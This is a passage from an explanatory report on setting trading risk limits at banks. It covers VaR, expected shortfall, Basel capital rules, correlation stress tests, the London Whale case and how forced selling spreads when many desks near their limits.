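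Falato and colleagues estimate that in a week when the S&P 500 fell by about 2%, banks' losses were smaller after the rule than before it by 14% of VaR. If losses grew in proportion, the difference in a 20% fall would be 1.4 times VaR. An exposure easy to miss in an ordinary week could therefore use up the firm's whole limit in a crash. The study shows why a bank should not treat a bond desk and an equity desk as independent just because they trade different products, although it does not cover 2007 or 2008.

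### Exceptions after the tariffs of April 2025

Share, bond and currency markets became much more volatile after President Trump announced tariffs on 2 April 2025. The largest US banks had more exceptions in the second quarter than in any quarter since 2021, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*, which drew on the banks' filings with the Federal Reserve.

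| Second quarter of 2025 | Exceptions | Total loss on those days | Average daily trading revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2 | $295m | $119m |
| JPMorgan Chase | 2 | $188m | $139m |
| Morgan Stanley | 1 | $87m | $91m |

These were highly profitable quarters for all three banks, so none of the losses threatened them. Two exceptions in a quarter are also weak evidence of a bad forecast, because a bank with an accurate 99% VaR would have at least two in about one of every seven quarters.

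For JPMorgan, however, this was the third cluster of exceptions in a row, and the Federal Reserve raised its capital multiplier to 3.5. A bank with that multiplier needs a sixth more capital for a given VaR than one with the minimum of three. People familiar with the bank told Global Trading that the increase followed automatically from the number of exceptions over 250 days. The penalty therefore did not depend on whether desks had lost money together or markets had become more volatile.

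JPMorgan's internal 95% VaR had about the expected number of exceptions in the same year. The two counts cover different periods and may not cover exactly the same positions. But a bank can have the expected number of moderately bad days and still have too many severe ones, which a test at 95% confidence alone would not reveal.

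## Setting limits on expected shortfall

A bank that does not trust its correlation estimates can give up the diversification credit and set desk VaR limits that add up to no more than the firm's limit. This keeps the firm's VaR within its limit if the desks' results jointly follow an elliptical distribution. However, if some desks have rare but large losses, the firm's VaR may exceed its limit even when the desks are independent.

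Suppose two independent desks sell protection against unlikely events, and each loses $100 million with a probability of 0.8% and otherwise breaks even. Like the option sellers described by Dresel and colleagues, each desk has a VaR of zero, here at 99% confidence. But the chance that at least one loses money is 1.59%, so their combined 99% VaR is $100 million. Both desks could do this business under VaR limits of zero.

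Expected shortfall (ES) averages the worst outcomes, so it takes these losses into account. The worst 1% of outcomes for one desk consists of the 0.8% in which it loses $100 million and another 0.2% in which it loses nothing, so its 99% ES is $80 million. For the pair, the worst 1% consists of the 0.0064% in which both desks lose $100 million and another 0.9936% in which only one does, so their combined ES is about $100.6 million.

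| $ million | Each desk | Sum of the two | Both desks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 99% ES | 80 | 160 | 100.6 |

### Subadditivity

A risk measure is subadditive if the risk of two portfolios together is never greater than the sum of their separate risks:

risk(A + B) ≤ risk(A) + risk(B)

Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath made this one of four requirements for a "coherent" risk measure in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999). VaR meets only the other three. Acerbi and Tasche proved in *On the Coherence of Expected Shortfall* (2002) that ES meets all four, even when losses come in jumps, as they do for the two desks above.

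The firm's expected shortfall (ES) can't exceed the sum of its desks' ES. In a record of 1,000 days, for example, the firm's 97.5% ES is its average loss on its worst 25 days, which equals the sum of the desks' average losses on those days. A desk's average loss on those days can't exceed its average loss on its own worst 25 days, which is the desk's ES.

Adding up VaRs gives a much weaker guarantee. The firm can lose more than the sum of its desks' VaRs only if at least one desk loses more than its own VaR. With ten desks and 99% VaRs, that could happen on as many as 10% of days. *Diversification quotients based on VaR and ES* shows more generally that if each of n desks has probability q of losing more than its VaR, the sum of those VaRs is at least the firm's VaR at probability n × q. With 70 desks and 99% VaRs, this guarantees only that the firm's loss will exceed the sum on at most 70%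 of days.

Those extremes occur only if the desks take turns having very large losses, which is unusual. But desks that sell protection against separate rare events can come fairly close. Ten independent desks like the two above would have a combined VaR limit of zero but lose money on 7.7% of days.

### What adding up ES limits guarantees

Suppose a firm with an ES limit of $50 million gives each of its ten desks an ES limit of $5 million. As long as every desk complies, the firm's ES can't exceed $50 million, however closely the desks' losses coincide. Risk managers who watch only the desks will therefore see at least one breach whenever the firm exceeds its limit. They might see none if the firm had allowed a diversification credit.

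This works only if all the desks use the same cut-off, holding period and scenarios, and each desk's loss distribution is right. For the desk with $5 billion of super-senior CDOs, a 97.5% ES based on the same corporate-bond prices would have been about as small as its VaR, and just as misleading.

Like a VaR limit, an ES limit caps a forecast and not the actual loss. The ES figures for the two desks selling protection add up to $160 million, but the desks could lose $200 million on the same day.

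If the desk limits add up to more than the firm's limit, an ES limit relies on correlation as a VaR limit does. For elliptical distributions with a mean of zero, ES is a fixed multiple of volatility, so the square-root formula for combining VaRs also applies to ES and gives the same results for the same limits. Replacing VaR with ES while keeping the diversification credit does little to address the risk of desks losing money together.

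### Limits on a desk's contribution

A bank can instead limit each desk's contribution to the firm's ES, meaning the desk's average loss on the firm's worst days. Dividing ES among desks in this way is called Euler allocation, and *Capital Allocation Under the Fundamental Review of Trading Book* (Li and Xing, 2019) adapts it to the international capital rules. If the firm's ES is $40 million, its three desks might contribute $25 million, $18 million and −$3 million, where the negative figure means that the third desk makes money on average on the firm's worst days.

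Desks' contributions to the firm's expected shortfall (ES) always add up to the firm's ES. If the limits on them add up to the firm's limit, the firm complies whenever its desks do, and it doesn't have to leave capacity unused in ordinary conditions. But a desk no longer controls its own usage. If one desk closes its positions, that can change which days are the firm's worst, and another desk may breach its limit without having traded. The firm also has to estimate how its desks lose money together, which it wouldn't need to do if it added up stand-alone ES limits.

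Scaringi and Bianchetti (2025), in *Sharpening Shapley Allocation*, compare several ways of dividing a bank's risk among its desks and prefer one that averages how much a desk adds to every possible group of other desks. Each of the two protection-selling desks adds $80 million on its own, or $20.6 million if the other is already included, so each is allocated $50.3 million. Seventy desks can form more than 10²¹ groups, so a large bank would have to estimate the average from a random sample. A desk's allocation also changes when other desks trade, so the method is probably more useful for charging desks for capital than for setting their day-to-day limits.

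### The Basel Committee's rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes international capital standards that countries then adopt in their own laws. After the 2008 crisis, it began rewriting the standards for trading. Its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) proposed replacing VaR with ES because VaR could not measure the size of extreme losses.

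The rules set the capital a bank must hold. They do not cap any desk's ES, and banks choose their own internal limits. But a bank that uses its own models under the rules must calculate ES every day for the whole bank and for each desk the models cover, so it will already have most of what it needs to set ES limits.

The Committee chose 97.5% confidence for ES to give a result broadly similar to a 99% VaR. For normally distributed losses, 97.5% ES is 2.34 standard deviations and 99% VaR is 2.33. The gap is still small for moderately fat tails, with ES about 7% higher than VaR under a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. The gap is much larger for the desk that loses $100 million with a probability of 0.8%, whose 99% VaR is zero and whose 97.5% ES is $32 million.

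A bigger change for many desks is that banks must calculate ES as if markets were in crisis. *Internal models approach*, part of the Basel Committee's current rules, requires a bank to search data going back to at least 2007 for the 12 months that would be worst for its present portfolio. The data from those months reflect the correlations of the time as well as the price moves. An earlier reform had added stressed VaR, calculated from a past crisis, to ordinary VaR. The Committee considered a single ES measure simpler.

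Many of the prices that affect a portfolio today have no history going back to 2007. The bank therefore selects a smaller set of prices and rates that do, and scales up the result:

ES = ES(smaller set, crisis) × ES(full set, past year) / ES(smaller set, past year)

If the three figures are $60 million, $24 million and $20 million, ES is $72 million (60 × 24/20). The smaller set must give at least 75% of the full ES on average over the previous 12 weeks, and the scaling ratio can't go below 1.

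This scaling can break subadditivity. Li and Xing construct two independent positions whose volatility in a crisis rises by very different amounts, and the charge for the two together exceeds the sum of the separate charges by less than half a percent. Even so, a bank that wants guaranteed subadditivity for its own limits should apply one common set of scenarios to every desk instead of scaling each desk separately.

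The rules also allow for positions that take longer to sell. Before the crisis, regulators assumed that a bank could sell or hedge any trading position within ten days. The current rules set this period at 10 days for the prices of large companies' shares, 20 for small companies' shares, 40 for the credit risk of highly rated corporate bonds and 60 for that of riskier ones. The longest period is 120 days. Banks scale up a ten-day ES by the square root of time, so a ten-day ES of $10 million on risky corporate bonds becomes $10 million × √(60/10), or $24.5 million. A desk limit based on one-day ES would treat those bonds the same as an equally volatile holding of large companies' shares.

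### Half the benefit of diversification

The Committee also limited how much diversification can reduce capital. A bank calculates its ES twice. One figure combines all its risks using the correlations in its model. The other is the sum of separate ES figures for interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads. The capital requirement is based on the average of the two. If ES is $90 million with full diversification and $150 million as a sum, the average is $120 million, so diversification reduces the figure by $30 million instead of $60 million.

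If the five risk classes are the same size, $30 million each, the $90 million corresponds to an average correlation of 0.2 and the $120 million to 0.55. The averaging therefore provides a fair margin for error beyond the crisis correlations already in the $90 million. That margin would not be enough at a correlation of 0.8, which would produce an ES of $137 million.

The averaging does not limit the benefit of diversification within a class of risk. Two desks that both trade shares still get the full benefit of a low correlation, so the averaging would not have helped a bank running the two share-trading strategies whose correlation rose from 18% to 84% in August 2007. To guard against this, a bank would have to apply the averaging to desks rather than classes of risk. The table shows the result for ten desks, a firm-wide ES limit of $43.6 million and an expected correlation of 0.1.

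| How the bank sets desk limits | Limit of each desk | Firm's ES at correlation 0.1 | Firm's ES at correlation 0.8 | Firm's ES at correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full diversification credit | $10.0m | $43.6m | $90.6m | $100m |
| Average of the two methods | $6.1m | $26.5m | $55.0m | $60.7m |
| Desk limits sum to the firm's limit | $4.4m | $19.0m | $39.5m | $43.6m |

With the average, the firm could exceed its limit by 26% at a correlation of 0.8, compared with 108% under the full diversification credit. Its desks would have limits about 40% larger than with no credit.

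### The industry's objection

In 2012 the Committee suggested that regulators set the correlations themselves. Three trade associations, ISDA, GFMA and IIF, opposed this in *Further Response Covering Diversification and Model Approval* (2013). They argued that raising a correlation always increases the measured risk of a portfolio that only owns assets, but a trading book may have as many short positions as long ones. As with the two oil companies' shares, a higher correlation can make a hedged position look safer.

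The associations also objected to setting correlations between desks, because these correlations change whenever traders change their positions and because a bank could reduce its capital requirement by redrawing the boundaries of its desks. They preferred a single model with realistic crisis correlations. In case supervisors insisted on a further constraint, they proposed a weighted average of the fully diversified figure and the sum of the figures for each type of risk, with more weight on the diversified figure for banks with better models.

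The Committee accepted that higher correlations could reduce the capital requirement of a trading book. But it said that estimated correlations had proved extremely unstable, especially in times of stress, and that the supposed benefits of diversification could disappear. It considered setting correlations between broad classes of risk, but decided that averaging was simpler. The averaging rule closely resembles the associations' fallback proposal, except that every bank gets a weight of one-half, however good its model is.

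Averaging overstates the risk of genuine hedges. Li and Xing describe two positions in different classes of risk that cancel out exactly. If each has an ES of $10 million, the pair can't lose money, but averaging its combined ES of zero with the $20 million sum of the separate figures still gives $10 million. A bank that used this method for its own limits might discourage desks from hedging across markets. That seems acceptable when the hedge depends on an unstable correlation, but not when a contract guarantees it.

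### Where the rules apply

In early December 2026, banks in the EU, the UK and the US were not yet using these ES rules to set their capital.

The EU was due to start applying the Basel III market risk rules on 1 January 2027. A legal act of June 2025 had delayed the start to that date, and the Council of the EU describes this as the last delay available to the European Commission. The Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, dated 4 June 2026, announced a multiplier to offset the rules' effect on the capital of adversely affected banks for three years from 1 January 2027. The European Parliament and the Council had three months to object, with a possible three-month extension.

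In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026) contains the final Basel 3.1 rules. Most take effect on 1 January 2027, but the part that covers banks' own models, including expected shortfall, starts a year later. Until then, banks keep their existing permissions to use models, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA consults on adjustments to its market risk internal model approach* (2026) reports that the authority was still considering changes in June.

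In March, the Federal Reserve (2026) proposed replacing VaR with an ES-based measure in the US. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) pointed out that the proposal had no implementation deadline. The Federal Reserve Board scheduled a vote on final rules for 10 December, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter.

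The EU and UK authorities both cited delays or uncertainty in other countries as a reason for their own caution. The new rules for models were also expected to raise banks' capital requirements, by an average of 54% among the 44 banks in a 2014 survey cited by Li and Xing. None of this prevents a bank from using ES for its internal limits now.

### Estimating an average from six days

A year has about 250 trading days, so the worst 2.5% is only about six of them. The Committee expected ES at 97.5% to be generally more stable than VaR at 99%, and often less sensitive to outliers. This is roughly right for normally distributed results, where the typical sampling error with 250 independent days is about 9% of ES, compared with 10% of VaR. For a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, the errors are about 20% and 19%, so the advantage disappears when tails are this fat.

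The claim about outliers is also doubtful for banks that calculate VaR directly from past days, because a larger loss on the worst day raises ES but not VaR. ES is meant to respond to such a loss, but a single day can then determine whether a desk is within its limit.

With an error of 20%, a desk whose true ES is 90% of its limit would appear to be in breach nearly three times in ten. Using 1,000 days of data instead of 250 would halve the error, but the older data may be less relevant.

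The capital rules make the shortage of data worse by using ten-day losses. A year contains only 25 separate ten-day periods. The rules allow banks to use overlapping periods, which gives them about 240, but the worst six may all come from the same fortnight.

When the data for a price are too poor to model, the rules require a stress scenario. If the bank can't produce one that its supervisor accepts, it must assume the maximum possible loss. Banks also can't use their own models for securitisations such as CDOs, because the Committee doubted that the models could capture the risk. A bank could sensibly apply the same restrictions when setting its own limits, since the sum of desk ES is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the bank's ES if any desk's figure is badly wrong.

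### Checking ES forecasts

A bank can check VaR by counting exceptions, but ES averages losses over days that mostly haven't happened yet, so no single day's loss shows whether the forecast was right. The Basel Committee's rules test VaR instead. A bank multiplies its average ES-based requirement by at least 1.5, and exceptions to its 99% VaR can raise that multiplier by up to 0.5. A bank whose losses exceed VaR on the expected number of days could therefore pass even if its ES greatly understated its losses on those days.

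Some statisticians had a deeper objection, which concerned elicitability. A risk measure is elicitable if forecasts of it can be scored so that reporting the true value gives the best expected score. For a 99% VaR, the score could be a penalty of 99 cents for every dollar by which the loss exceeds the forecast and one cent for every dollar by which it falls short. Gneiting showed in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011) that no such score exists for ES alone.

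A small example shows why no score works for ES. One desk always loses $10 million. Another loses $25 million with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. Both have a 97.5% ES of $10 million, so if a score worked for ES, $10 million would have the best expected score for each desk. It would also have the best expected score for a third desk that copies one or the other each day on a coin toss, because any forecast's expected score for that desk is the average of its expected scores for the first two. But the third desk's ES is $13 million.

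Fissler and Ziegel replied in *Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle* (2016) that VaR and ES can be scored together, so a bank can rank models on the pair of forecasts. Acerbi and Székely argued in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall* (2014) that elicitability matters for comparing models but not for testing whether a particular one is accurate. These replies seem to settle the objection in principle, but in practice a bank still has few bad days on which to test its ES forecasts.

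One of Acerbi and Székely's tests divides each loss that exceeded VaR by the ES forecast for that day. The ratios should average 1. Suppose a desk's ES forecast is always $10 million, and its six exceptions in a year are losses of $7.5 million, $8 million, $8.5 million, $10 million, $12 million and $26 million. The average ratio is 1.2, which suggests that actual ES was 20% higher than forecast. If the tail were normal, the typical error in this average would be about 0.06, and 1.2 would be strong evidence against the forecast. If the tail followed a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, the typical error would be about 0.17, and 1.2 could easily be bad luck.

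A bank can also count exceptions at several cut-offs, such as 97.5%, 98.5%, 99% and 99.5%. ES is the average of the VaRs beyond its own cut-off, so if the VaRs at these cut-offs all look right, ES is less likely to be far wrong. But the test provides little information about losses beyond the highest cut-off, and a desk selling protection against rare events may never have experienced such losses.

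### A crisis unlike the last one

Calculating ES from a past crisis protects a bank against another crisis of the same kind. The bond crisis of 1998 barely affected Khandani and Lo's simulated share-trading strategy, so an ES limit based on that year would have given a desk running the strategy far too little protection in August 2007.

Under the Basel rules, the bank reviews its choice of crisis period at least every quarter and picks the worst one for its portfolio as a whole. That period may be mild for an individual desk. If shares fell sharply in the chosen year and government bonds rose, a desk that owns government bonds could have a low ES and build up a large position within its limit. For its own limits, a bank can calculate each desk's ES in several crises and use the highest figure. The sum of those figures is still at least as large as the firm's ES in any one of the crises.

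Traders can also learn which period the bank uses. A desk with a limit based on 2008 can take more risk in assets that held their value that year while its ES stays low. If many desks respond to their limits this way, they will hold similar positions and could all lose money at the same time in a different kind of crisis.

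## Setting limits on stress losses

An ES limit depends on how often the bank thinks extreme losses will occur, and the bank has very few bad days from which to judge. A stress limit caps what a desk, or the whole firm, would lose in one specified scenario, such as a 30% fall in share prices, regardless of how likely the bank thinks that scenario is.

### Adding up losses in one scenario

Risk managers first write the scenario as a list of market moves, such as a 30% fall in share prices and a one-percentage-point fall in interest rates. They then revalue every position at the new prices. Each desk's stress loss is the total fall in the value of its positions, and the firm's stress loss is the sum across desks. They compare each loss with its limit.

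Banks need to revalue options fully under stress, because scaling up the loss from a small price move can miss a large loss. Suppose a desk has sold options that let their buyers sell it shares for $180 million, and the shares are now worth $200 million. Just before the options expire, a 1% fall in the shares costs the desk nothing, so multiplying that result by 20 gives an estimated loss of zero for a 20% fall. But after a 20% fall, the desk must pay $180 million for shares worth $160 million, which is $20 million more than they are worth.

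Within a scenario, the bank can add up its desks' losses without estimating correlations. If one desk would lose $30 million and another $15 million, together they would lose $45 million. The total is lower only if another desk holds positions that would gain at the scenario's prices.

The bank still makes an assumption about how markets move together when it writes the scenario. If shares fall and government bonds rise in the scenario, the bonds will appear to protect the bank. A careful risk manager would also run a version in which both fall.

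### Shared scenarios and each desk's worst

The table shows a bank with three desks and three scenarios. A negative figure is a gain.

| Stress loss, $ million | Share crash | Jump in interest rates | Credit squeeze | Desk's worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share desk | 30 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Corporate-bond desk | 15 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Government-bond desk | −20 | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Firm | 25 | 40 | 30 | Sum: 75 |

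Suppose the bank limits only its losses in the share crash. The government-bond desk could double its holdings, and the firm's loss in the crash would drop from $25 million to $5 million. But its loss from a jump in interest rates would rise from $40 million to $60 million, and no limit would prevent that.

The bank could instead limit each desk's loss in whichever scenario is worst for that desk. With limits of $30 million, $25 million and $20 million, the firm can't lose more than $75 million in any of the three scenarios, whatever the desks hold. With the present positions, the firm's worst loss is only $40 million, but to guarantee that maximum this way, the bank would have to cut every desk's limit by almost half.

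If the bank keeps the larger desk limits alongside a firm-wide limit of $40 million, it has granted a diversification credit of $35 million. The credit relies on the desks having different worst scenarios. The share desk could switch to shares that fall most when interest rates rise, and the corporate-bond desk could buy longer-dated bonds. All three desks might then reach their limits in the same scenario.

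A more precise method is to give each desk a separate limit in each scenario, so that the desk limits for a scenario add up to the firm's limit for that scenario. That takes nine limits here, but 70 desks and 20 scenarios would need 1,400.

The bank also has to decide whether to count gains. The firm's loss of $25 million in the share crash depends on the government-bond desk making $20 million. If that desk sells its bonds, it breaches no limit, but the firm's loss rises to $45 million. It seems safest to count gains as zero when setting desk limits, unless the desk has agreed to keep the hedge. The firm's daily stress loss can still include gains on positions the desks hold that day.

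### Raising the correlations

A bank can also keep its VaR calculation and stress the correlations in it. One simple method mixes the estimated correlation matrix with a matrix in which every correlation is 1:

stressed matrix = (1 − w) × estimated matrix + w × matrix of ones

The weight w runs from 0, which leaves the correlations unchanged, to 1, which removes all diversification. For the ten-desk bank, setting w to 0.5 raises the correlation between desks from 0.1 to 0.55 and the firm's VaR from $43.6 million to $77.1 million.

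The mixed matrix is always valid, meaning that no combination of positions has a negative variance. With the matrix of ones, the variance of any combination is the square of a sum, which can't be negative. The mixed matrix gives a weighted average of that variance and the variance under the original matrix, which can't be negative either.

The bank doesn't even need the full matrix. It can calculate the result from the firm's VaR and the sum of the desks' VaRs:

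stressed VaR = √( (1 − w) × (VaR of the firm)² + w × (sum of desk VaRs)² )

When w is one-half, this is slightly stricter than the Basel rule that averages the diversified figure and the sum. That rule would give $71.8 million for the ten desks.

Past crises offer some guidance on the choice of w. *Correlation scenarios and correlation stress testing* (Packham and Woebbeking, 2023) reports that the average correlation between the shares of 535 large American and German companies rose from 0.32 in the 250 trading days before Lehman Brothers failed to 0.50 in the 250 days after. A w of about 0.26 would produce that increase. A w of about 0.80 would be needed to match the two share-trading strategies whose correlation went from 0.18 to 0.84 in August 2007. For the ten desks, these weights give a firm-wide VaR of about $64 million and $92 million respectively. An equal mix lies between the two,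 so it is a reasonable starting point but not a worst case.

### When lower correlations increase the risk

Applying the same method to correlations between markets can make hedged positions look safer. In the earlier example of two oil companies, one desk owned shares in the first and another had shorted the second. An equal mix raises the correlation between the shares from 0.9 to 0.95, and the desks' combined VaR falls from $4.5 million to $3.2 million. To stress this hedge, the bank has to lower the correlation.

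Applying the mix to the desks' results avoids this mistake. The correlation between those results rises from −0.9 to 0.05, and the desks' combined VaR rises to $14.5 million. But if one desk holds both positions, its own VaR already includes the hedge, and stressing correlations between desks does not change that VaR. The bank therefore also has to stress the market correlations within each desk.

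In the 2012 "London Whale" case, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives held by its Chief Investment Office in London. *A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress testing* (Packham and Woebbeking, 2018) describes how the portfolio grew. Traders estimated that selling the positions would cost up to $590 million, so managers chose to reduce the risk gradually by adding positions that were supposed to offset the existing ones. By 23 March 2012, the portfolio's net notional amount (the face value of the credit protection it had sold, minus what it had bought) was about $157 billion.

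Packham and Woebbeking modelled the correlation between any two positions by how much they differed:

correlation = exp( −(β₁ × difference₁ + β₂ × difference₂ + …) )

The formula used five differences between positions, including region, credit quality and index series. Each difference has a coefficient, β, that measures how much it reduces the correlation. For region, β was 0.35, so an American and a European position that were otherwise alike had a correlation of 0.70. Doubling β would reduce the correlation to 0.50. A risk manager can therefore stress one economic relationship, such as the link between American and European credit, and the formula changes the correlation of every affected pair consistently.

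They then searched for the correlations that would produce the highest one-day 99% VaR. One search covered only the most plausible 99% of scenarios, judged by how the βs had varied over the previous year or so. Another had no such restriction.

| | VaR with correlations stressed | VaR with correlations and volatility stressed |
|---|---|---|
| No stress | $339m | $355m |
| Worst plausible correlations | $381m (+12%) | $617m (+74%) |
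| Worst correlations of any kind | $621m (+83%) | $1,253m (+253%) |

The unstressed figures differ because the second column uses a distribution with fatter tails. In the worst plausible case, four of the five βs rose, so the danger came mainly from positions moving apart.

The plausible scenario was too mild. Different series of the same index had been very closely correlated, with a β of only 0.05. But the correlation between two series of the main American index broke down when the bank began to sell, according to research by Cont and Wagalath that Packham and Woebbeking cite. The bank's positions were so large that its own trades probably changed the correlation. The β for different series was also the main source of risk in the unrestricted search.

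Even the unrestricted figures are far below $6.2 billion. They measure one-day risk, while the bank was stuck with its positions for much longer. A correlation stress test could have shown that the hedges were fragile, but the bank also needed to ask how long it would take to close its positions.

Higher correlations are the danger for a portfolio that only owns shares. In Packham and Woebbeking's study of 535 companies, the worst scenario always involved a rise in correlations, which often increased VaR by more than 50% in calm markets. The increase in VaR was smaller during the crises of 2008 and 2020, when actual correlations moved towards the stressed ones. However, the data used to build the scenario included both crises, so these results do not show that the method would have predicted them.

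### Stressed VaR and the global market shock

The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009) required banks to calculate a stressed VaR alongside ordinary VaR. Both measures used the bank's current positions, but ordinary VaR applied the latest year of market data, while stressed VaR applied data from a year of significant losses. The Committee introduced stressed VaR because most banks' trading losses in the crisis had been much larger than their minimum capital requirements. The Basel ES rules have since replaced stressed VaR.

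Stressed VaR is useful as an internal limit because it doesn't loosen in calm markets. If volatility halves, a desk with an ordinary VaR limit of $10 million can eventually double its positions. A stressed VaR limit prevents that, because the bank still measures the positions with crisis data. Stressed VaR also reflects crisis correlations, but only those of the chosen year, and like any VaR it doesn't measure how large the losses beyond the VaR figure could be.

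The Federal Reserve's global market shock, part of the annual stress tests for banks with large trading operations, is a scenario rather than a VaR. The Fed specifies sudden changes in a large set of share prices, interest rates, exchange rates, credit spreads and commodity prices. The banks' trading positions on one date are then revalued as if all these changes had happened at once, with no time to sell or hedge.

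A market shock set by supervisors can reveal an exposure that many desks share, and the bank can't choose a scenario that suits its own portfolio. But the shock tests only the positions held on a single date. Desks can change their positions the next day, so the bank still needs daily stress limits.

### Working backwards from a large loss

A reverse stress test starts with a loss and works backward to scenarios that could cause it. The Counterparty Risk Management Policy Group's *Containing Systemic Risk* (2008), a financial industry report, recommended that banks assume a loss of several billion dollars over a short period and work out how their actual positions could produce it.

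Suppose a firm loses $10 million for each 1% fall in shares and $5 million for each 0.1-percentage-point rise in credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay. It could lose $500 million if shares fell by 50%, or if they fell by 30% and spreads rose by four percentage points. Managers can then discuss which scenario is most plausible and which desks would lose money in it.

The Policy Group expected that a very large loss would usually involve contagion, with trouble spreading from one firm or market to others. Ordinary stress tests often left this out. A bank running a reverse stress test might find, for example, that it could lose $500 million only if a hedge failed at the same time as the fund on the other side of it.

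Managers may ignore a stress test's result if they think the scenario's price moves are too extreme or its correlations unlikely. Reverse stress testing avoids this problem by having them help work out what could cause a given loss. The Policy Group wanted senior people from both trading and risk control to take part. A large bank cannot search for every possible cause, so the test depends heavily on the participants' imagination.

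### Limits on gross size

A gross notional limit caps the total face value of a desk's positions without subtracting shorts from longs, so a desk can't get around it by adding a hedge.

The ten largest positions in the London Whale portfolio show the difference between net and gross exposure. According to Packham and Woebbeking's figures, the bank had sold protection on about $205 billion of credit and bought it on $68 billion, which made the net amount about $138 billion and the gross amount $273 billion. Every new hedge would have used up more of a gross limit. The largest single position was equal to about half of the net amount outstanding in its market, which should have been a clear warning that it would be hard to sell.

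Gross limits are crude because they treat $100 million of three-month government bills the same as $100 million of risky 30-year bonds, and they penalise sound hedges as much as fragile ones. A bank can reduce the first problem by setting separate limits for each type of product. Gross limits make sense as an outer boundary, with stress limits inside it.

### What supervisors found in 2007

Banks ran stress tests before the crisis. Some of the firms that the Senior Supervisors Group questioned in 2007 said the price moves in their tests had roughly matched what happened. Others said credit spreads had risen further, and stayed high for longer, than they had assumed.

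Several firms that lost money had based their stress tests and their VaR on the same historical data. The tests moved one market variable at a time, and supervisors concluded that the results provided no new information. For example, if VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and the stress test is a four-standard-deviation move in the same price, the stress loss on a simple position is always about 1.7 times its VaR. A stress limit of $17 million is then equivalent to a VaR limit of $10 million.

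A stress test based on the same corporate-bond data as the VaR would have failed just as badly for the desk with $5 billion of subprime CDOs. Even a ten-standard-deviation move would have produced a stress loss of only $10 million, although the desk could lose $1 billion.

Some firms also assumed that a shock would be short. One did so because it unrealistically believed it could reduce its positions in time. Others omitted promised but unfunded loans from their firm-wide stress tests.

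Risk managers often struggled to persuade their superiors to take severe scenarios seriously. Some told the supervisors that senior managers and business heads found larger shocks less plausible. This is a serious weakness because a stress limit works only if managers will turn down profitable business to stay within it.

Firms that avoided significant losses had additional measures that assumed different correlations in calm and stressed markets. This is only modest support for correlation stress tests, because the sample was small, supervisors judged the firms after the event, and the more successful firms also tended to value their positions more carefully and share information better.

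In 2009 the Senior Supervisors Group reported that most firms it had interviewed still had no regular, robust stress test covering the whole firm, and only two said they ran reverse stress tests. Few boards were willing to state the sum of their risk limits as an overall appetite for risk. Firms also rarely showed their boards how much capital would remain after a severe loss, or how managers could restore it. A board needs that information to set a firm-wide limit on stress losses.

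Under the Basel market-risk rules, as reproduced by Better Regulation, a supervisor can approve a bank's internal models only if the bank regularly conducts stress tests. The Bank for International Settlements' published principles on stress testing call for a range of methods, from simple sensitivity tests to enterprise-wide scenarios and reverse stress tests. The principles are deliberately broad to suit different banks and countries, so each bank has a lot of responsibility for choosing scenarios that would hurt it.

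### Objections to stress limits

Critics object that stress tests prepare a bank for the last crisis, as do ES limits based on a past crisis. Historical scenarios were still the most common kind in 2009 because managers found them credible.

The bank can respond by inventing scenarios based on its present positions. For instance, it could assume a 10% move against it in every share in which both its desks and other funds have positions. The bank needs a reasonable idea of which positions are crowded to do this, but it doesn't need a historical precedent. Historical scenarios are still worth keeping because they show managers that moves of that size do happen.

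Another objection is that a scenario has no probability attached. A bank can't tell whether to expect a $400 million stress loss every ten years or every thousand, so it may spend too much protecting itself against the wrong event. Packham and Woebbeking try to solve this by estimating how far a set of correlations is from those of the recent past. But by that standard, the breakdown that hurt JPMorgan Chase would have seemed very unlikely. Their method is probably better for ranking scenarios than for deciding which ones to ignore.

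The lack of a probability for a stress loss is not a serious problem for many limits, because the board can ask whether the firm would survive the loss and still be able to trade. If it wouldn't, a precise probability adds little, especially since estimates for such rare events are unreliable.

The most practical objection is that traders can satisfy a stress limit with positions that do well in the chosen scenario and badly in others. The London Whale traders relied heavily on a measure of what the portfolio would lose if all credit spreads rose by 10% at once, and balanced their positions to keep that loss low. Suppose one position gains $100 million in that scenario and another loses $100 million. The measured loss is zero, but if only the second position's spreads rise by 10%, the bank loses $100 million.

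They also bought short-term credit protection and sold longer-term protection to comply with stress limits, as Packham and Woebbeking recount from the US Senate's investigation. These trades hedged the portfolio in the near term but added to its long-term credit risk.

More scenarios make it harder for a desk to meet its stress limit by hedging only against the moves being tested, particularly if some scenarios target the desk's hedges. For each large pair of offsetting positions, risk managers can add a scenario in which the two sides stop offsetting each other. They should also test moves of several sizes, because a desk can buy options that protect it against a 30% fall in shares but not a 15% one.

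Changing the scenarios often would make them harder to evade, but the bank would then struggle to tell whether a higher stress loss came from new positions or a new test. Many of the managers the Senior Supervisors Group interviewed wanted tests that kept up with business conditions but were stable enough to track risk over time. A bank can do both by keeping a fixed set of scenarios for its formal limits and adding others that traders don't know in advance.

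## Responding when many desks approach their limits at once

A VaR limit tightens when markets become more volatile, while a stress limit doesn't, because it uses fixed price moves. If prices start to swing more widely, a desk's VaR can rise above its limit even though the desk hasn't traded, and the desk then has to sell. When many desks sell for this reason, prices fall further and desks that had little in common start losing money on the same days, so VaR limits can help create the correlation that makes them fail.

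### One round of forced selling

Suppose a desk owns $600 million of corporate bonds and has a VaR of $8 million, or 80% of its $10 million limit. If volatility rises by half, its VaR becomes $12 million. To get back to $10 million, the desk must cut its position by a sixth, which means selling $100 million of bonds. In general:

share of the position to sell = 1 − 1 / (share of limit in use × volatility multiple)

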